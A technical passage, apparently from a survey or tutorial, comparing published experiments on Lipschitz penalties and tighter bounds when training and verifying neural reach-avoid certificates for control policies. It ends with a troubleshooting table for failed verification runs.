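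The threshold penalty can use any bound whose gradient is easy to compute. Training with the product bound is safe even if the verifier uses a tighter one, because if the product bound is within the threshold, any smaller valid bound is too. This is useful when the tighter bound comes from a semidefinite program or branch and bound, which are too slow to run at every training step.

Keeping the product bound in the penalty makes less sense when the tighter method is weighted norms, because they take almost the same amount of computation. With a ceiling of 5, the example network has a penalty of 10 − 5 = 5 under the product bound, although its exact Lipschitz constant is 4. Training would keep changing a network that already meets the ceiling. With weighted norms and averaging, the penalty is zero.

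Weighted norms also spread the gradient over more weights. In a certificate with two inputs, 128 hidden units and one output, the gradient affects up to 256 of the 384 weights instead of 129. These 256 are all the weights from the most influential input and all the weights to the output. The gradient is largest for the incoming weights of hidden units that have a large effect on V.

A separate penalty is not always necessary. Badings and colleagues train V and π with a loss that has no threshold penalty, and the Lipschitz constants enter it only through the required margin. Their certificates have fixed levels at the initial and unsafe states, so the learner cannot satisfy the loss simply by shrinking V. In their main experiments, however, they do penalise large Lipschitz constants during the initial PPO training of the policy.

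For an existing certificate, the methods that need the least computation should come first. The candidate from the previous section failed with L_V = 5 and a smallest decrease of 0.05. If weighted norms and averaging lower L_V to 4, the required margin falls to 0.048 and the same network passes. If they do not, local constants and refinement come next, followed by a slower global method.

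## What the experiments show and how failure appears

The published experiments differ in many settings besides the threshold penalty, so we can learn little about the penalty by comparing their running times. The table lists the main differences between three of them.

| | Lechner and colleagues | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Ranking supermartingale | Reach-avoid | Reach-avoid, ordinary and logarithmic |
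| Hidden layers in V (128 units each) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Policy during the loop | Fixed | Trained with V | Trained with V |
| Threshold penalty on V | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold penalty on π | During PPO | During the loop | During PPO |
| Reported result | One figure per setting | Highest probability verified | Average over 10 random seeds |

### Stability certificates for fixed policies

Lechner and colleagues verified one fixed policy for each of their two systems. They used the settings described earlier, including λ = 0.0005, a margin cap of 4 and a training mesh of 0.1. Their computer had four processor cores and an 11 GB graphics card. The linear system passed in the fourth round, after 559 seconds, and the pendulum in the second, after 176 seconds.

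These are the faster of two results for each system. The two settings differ in whether the verifier splits failing cells into smaller ones.

| System | Splits failing cells | Rounds | Mesh | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 4 | 0.002 | 559 |
| Linear | Yes | 4 | 0.01 | 3,007 |
| Pendulum | No | 5 | 0.002 | 2,020 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 2 | 0.01 | 176 |

Splitting made the pendulum experiment about 11 times faster and the linear system experiment about 5 times slower, so the paper draws no general conclusion about it. One likely reason for the mixed results is that splitting replaces each failing cell with 100 smaller ones, and the verifier abandons the attempt if any of them fails. The extra work saves time only when the candidate is already nearly good enough. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since there is only one figure per setting.

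The paper does not give L_V or L_π for the final networks, but its plot of the pendulum certificate V gives a rough lower bound on L_V. V ranges from about 0 to 2 and no two states are more than 1 apart, so its exact Lipschitz constant is at least about 2. With the published settings and L_f = 8.4, the ceiling on L_V drops below 2 once L_π exceeds about 1.26. If L_π was higher than that, the certificate passed verification even though its product bound was still above the ceiling.

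### Reach-avoid certificates with both networks penalised

Žikelić and colleagues tested the linear system, the pendulum and a collision-avoidance task in which an agent must get past two obstacles. They allowed three hours per run and reported the highest probability that passed verification. For comparison, they also trained a ranking supermartingale while ignoring the unsafe set, then calculated the probability it guaranteed.

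| System | Ranking supermartingale, converted afterwards | Reach-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% |

This comparison shows the benefit of including safety in the training loss. It does not test the Lipschitz penalty, because both methods include it.

A second experiment started from poor policies, which PPO had trained for only 20 iterations instead of 100. With these policies fixed, all three systems failed after 7 to 10 rounds. When the learner could also change the policy, the linear system reached 96.7% in four rounds and collision avoidance reached 80.9% in three. The pendulum still failed, after seven rounds.

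Joint training may have helped by correcting the policy's behaviour, by lowering L_π, which is impossible when the policy is fixed, or both. This experiment does not separate the two effects. The linear system also did better from the poor policy (96.7%) than from the well-trained one (93.3%), so a difference of a few percentage points between single results means little.

### Logarithmic certificates and tighter bounds

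The experiments of Badings and colleagues give the best evidence on how much the Lipschitz bound matters. They tested ordinary and logarithmic certificates, each with either the product bound on the networks' Lipschitz constants or their own tighter bound, which uses weighted norms and averaging. All four combinations started from the same policies, which PPO had trained for 100,000 steps with a penalty on product bounds above 10.

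None of the four has a threshold penalty on V. The training mesh in τK starts at 0.001 for most of the two-dimensional systems and shrinks by 20% per round. The verifier's mesh starts at 0.01, and the verifier can split a failing cell down to a tenth of its mesh size.

The next table gives average running times in seconds. A dash means at least 3 of the 10 runs exceeded the 30-minute limit. If one or two did, the number of successful runs is in brackets. The hard version of the linear system places unsafe blocks between the initial states and the target.

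| System | Certificate, bound | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logarithmic, tighter | 47 | 50 | 52 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 42 |
| | Logarithmic, product | 54 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 51 |
| | Ordinary, tighter | 45 | 42 | 51 | 79 | 180 | 545 (9) | – |
| | Ordinary, product | 88 | 89 | 86 | 308 | 699 | – | – |
| Linear, hard | Logarithmic, tighter | 103 | 109 | 109 | 110 | 127 | 138 | 175 (9) |
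| | Logarithmic, product | 283 | 386 | 497 | 668 | – | – | – |
| | Ordinary, either bound | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pendulum | Logarithmic, tighter | 77 | 71 | 72 | 85 | 99 | 107 | 137 |
| | Logarithmic, product | 226 | 229 | 235 | 216 | 221 | 239 | 218 |
| | Ordinary, tighter | 108 | 191 | – | – | – | – | – |
| | Ordinary, product | 721 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Collision avoidance | Logarithmic, tighter | 69 (8) | 68 | 81 | 94 | 108 | 122 | 137 |
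| | Logarithmic, product | 107 | 116 | 126 | 147 | 170 | 188 | 227 |
| | Ordinary, tighter | 117 | 152 | 180 | 391 | – | – | – |
| | Ordinary, product | 252 (8) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Logarithmic certificates with the tighter bound succeeded on all 28 combinations of system and probability, and on 25 with the product bound. Ordinary certificates succeeded on 12 with the tighter bound and 7 with the product bound. The logarithm therefore matters most for reaching high probabilities, where an ordinary certificate has to be extremely steep.

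At lower probabilities, using the tighter bound can save more time than switching to a logarithmic certificate. For the pendulum at 80%, the tighter bound reduced the time for an ordinary certificate from 721 to 108 seconds, while a logarithmic certificate with the product bound still took 226. On the easy linear system, logarithmic certificates took about 50 seconds with either bound.

The averages leave out runs that timed out. For the hard linear system at 99.9999%, the standard deviation is only 25 seconds, and it would be far larger if a run of 1,800 seconds were included. A time with a bracketed number therefore makes the method look somewhat faster than it was.

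The effect is larger on two systems with three state variables. For the triple integrator, an extension of the linear system, logarithmic certificates at probabilities from 90% to 99.9999% took 453 to 522 seconds with the tighter bound and 1,130 to 1,225 seconds with the product bound. For a robot moving in a plane, only the two improvements together worked, taking 292 to 400 seconds at probabilities up to 99.99% and failing at 99.9999%.

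### How steep certificates become without a penalty

Badings and colleagues also measured the Lipschitz constants of their final networks. They ran the branch-and-bound program LipBaB on each network for up to 10 minutes to get lower and upper limits on the exact constant. The last column below is the smallest constant a valid logarithmic certificate could have, calculated from the distance between the initial and unsafe sets. The other figures are averages over the seeds.

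| System | Probability | Bound on V in the verifier | Limits on the exact constant | Smallest possible constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 39 | 5.6 to 39 | 1.4 |
| Linear | 99.9999% | 84 | 15 to 84 | 12 |
| Linear, hard | 80% | 94 | 21 to 85 | 4.0 |
| Linear, hard | 99.9999% | 545 | 92 to 421 | 35 |
| Pendulum | 80% | 11 | 6.9 to 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Pendulum | 99.9999% | 120 | 67 to 81 | 46 |

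No threshold penalty acted on V, yet the pendulum certificates are at most about 1.8 times as steep as the theoretical minimum, so a penalty could not have made them much flatter. The verifier's bound was also fairly tight, at 1.2 to 1.8 times the exact Lipschitz constant.

The certificates for the hard linear system are at least 2.7 times as steep as the minimum at 99.9999%, and at least 5 times as steep at 80%. A penalty might have helped. However, V has to guide the system around the unsafe blocks, so some of the extra slope may be necessary, and a low threshold could have made a valid certificate impossible.

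For the easy linear system, LipBaB did not improve on the tighter method's upper limit within 10 minutes. The exact constant could be anywhere between the lower limit and the verifier's bound, so that bound may be up to seven times too large.

### Policies trained without a Lipschitz penalty

Another experiment in the same paper replaced PPO with four other reinforcement-learning algorithms and trained the initial policies without a Lipschitz penalty. The required probability was 99.9999%, and the certificate was logarithmic with the tighter bound. With four algorithms and two settings of the later training loss, there are eight results per system for each length of initial training.

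After 100,000 steps of initial training, the policies without the penalty took 66 to 185 seconds on the linear system, compared with 42 seconds for the PPO policy with the penalty. On the pendulum, one of the eight combinations failed and the others took 193 to 708 seconds, compared with 137 seconds for the PPO policy with the penalty. On the hard linear system and collision avoidance, some policies without the penalty took less time than the PPO policy with it.

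A Lipschitz penalty during initial training is therefore not essential for this method. The learner continues to train the policy inside the loop, and L_π is part of τK, so a policy that starts with a large L_π can still end with a smaller one. It is less clear whether the penalty saves time, because the algorithm, the reward and some loss settings changed along with it.

Longer initial training often made verification harder. After a million steps, all four pendulum policies passed verification with one loss setting, but only one did with the other. Badings and colleagues suggest that longer training may fit the policy too closely to its reward. This could happen through steeper policies, but the paper does not report how L_π changed during training.

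### The missing comparison

The most direct test of the threshold penalty would be to train the same certificates with and without it, changing nothing else. Lechner and colleagues keep the penalty in every run and vary only the grid refinement. The main experiments of Žikelić and colleagues vary the type of certificate and whether the policy can change. Ansaripour and colleagues give no figures for the penalty alone.

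Neustroev and colleagues penalise a product of row-sum norms when training their continuous-time certificates. Their verifier does not need a Lipschitz constant for V, so the penalty can help only indirectly, by narrowing the intervals the verifier computes. Their results could not establish whether such a penalty helps with a verifier that requires a margin of τK.

Badings and colleagues give the most direct assessment of the penalty's effect. They write that it has "no substantial effect in combination with our method", because the method already lowers the Lipschitz constant considerably. They add that setting the threshold too low can make training harder, but they give no figures for either claim.

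The first statement is plausible because τK has a strong effect in their loss. They multiply the decrease term by 10, so with a training mesh of 0.001 and A = L_f(L_π + 1) + 1 = 6, raising L_V by 1 adds 0.06 to the loss if every training point shows a violation. A penalty with λ = 0.001 would add only 0.001. If gradients pass through K, τK has a stronger effect than the penalty as long as more than about 2% of the points show a violation.

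Their reason for dropping the penalty does not apply to the combination of ordinary certificates and the product bound, which has neither of their improvements. This combination might have done better with a penalty. It verified the linear system at 99.9%, above the 93.3% of Žikelić and colleagues, but reached only 80% on the pendulum and collision avoidance, where Žikelić and colleagues had reached over 90%. The networks, hardware, time limits and refinement methods also differ, so these figures do not show whether the penalty helped.

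The existing experiments indicate that a smaller computed Lipschitz constant often makes verification much faster, and that a separate threshold penalty on V is unnecessary when τK is in the loss and the certificate has fixed levels. It remains open how much the penalty helps with the product bound, or with a ranking supermartingale, which has no fixed levels.

A direct test with two values of λ (0 and 0.0005), four systems and 10 seeds would need 80 runs, which would take at most 40 hours on one computer with a 30-minute limit per run. With ten seeds, the test would still detect only large effects. Ordinary certificates with the product bound took an average of 308 seconds on the linear system at 99%, with a standard deviation of 157. With that much variation, the two averages would have to differ by about 140 seconds, nearly half the running time, to be clearly distinguishable from chance.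 Reporting the final L_V and the smallest decrease divided by L_V would make smaller effects easier to see.

### Diagnosing a failed run

The number of failing points alone does not identify the problem. Suppose K = 30 and the mesh is 0.002, so the required margin is 0.06. The average decrease D at each grid point could then follow either of two patterns:

- D lies between 0.045 and 0.055 everywhere, so every point fails by a small amount. A mesh just below 0.0015 would be enough, which raises the number of points from 105,000 to about 187,000.
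- D is above 0.09 at 95% of the points and 0.01 at the rest. A uniform grid would need a mesh of about 0.00033 and 3.8 million points. Refining only the failing cells requires about 290,000.

The second certificate has the smaller minimum decrease, but only a small part of the grid needs attention. Printing the distribution of D, or plotting D over the states, makes the two cases easy to tell apart.

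Memory can run out well before the grid becomes too large to check. With 105,000 grid points, 100 noise cells and 128 hidden units, the upper and lower limits for one hidden layer take about 10.8 GB in 32-bit arithmetic, which would nearly fill the graphics card that Lechner and colleagues used. Checking 1,000 grid points at a time reduces this to about 0.1 GB and gives the same result.

The last column of the table separates published experience from reasoning based on the method.

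| What happens | What to print | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point fails by a similar amount | Smallest decrease divided by L_V, next to τA | Compute a tighter bound, then refine the mesh | Badings and colleagues report the benefit of tighter bounds; the order is reasoning |
| V becomes flat | L_V and the range of V | Check the penalty's sign, train towards a fixed decrease and restart from an earlier network | Reasoning |
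| The policy stops stabilising the system | Share of simulated runs that reach the target | Train longer with PPO, freeze π for the first rounds or raise its ceiling | Žikelić and colleagues report failures from poor starting policies, and Ansaripour and colleagues report that freezing helps; raising the ceiling is reasoning |
| The grid exceeds memory | Grid points × noise cells × units in the widest layer | Check the grid in batches, then start coarser and refine locally | Reasoning |
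| Failures cluster in one region | D and the average step length there | Split the cells if D is positive; otherwise add training points, or enlarge the target if the system barely moves near its edge | Lechner and colleagues report mixed results from splitting; the rest is reasoning |
| L_V stays at the ceiling while many points fail | L_V, the ceiling and the share of violations | Raise the ceiling or remove the penalty | Badings and colleagues report that a low ceiling can hamper training, without figures |
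| The training loss is near zero but V fails | Sampled decrease and the verifier's decrease at failing points | Use a larger training mesh, more samples or more noise cells | Lechner and colleagues use a larger training mesh for this reason; the rest is reasoning |
| Splitting cells takes most of the time | Number of new cells and abandoned attempts | Choose the new mesh separately for each cell, or turn splitting off | Lechner and colleagues report a slowdown on the linear system; Badings and colleagues choose the mesh for each cell |
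| Some seeds pass and others time out | Result for each seed | Run several seeds and keep any certificate that passes | Badings and colleagues report success on 5 of 10 seeds in four dimensions; the remedy is reasoning |
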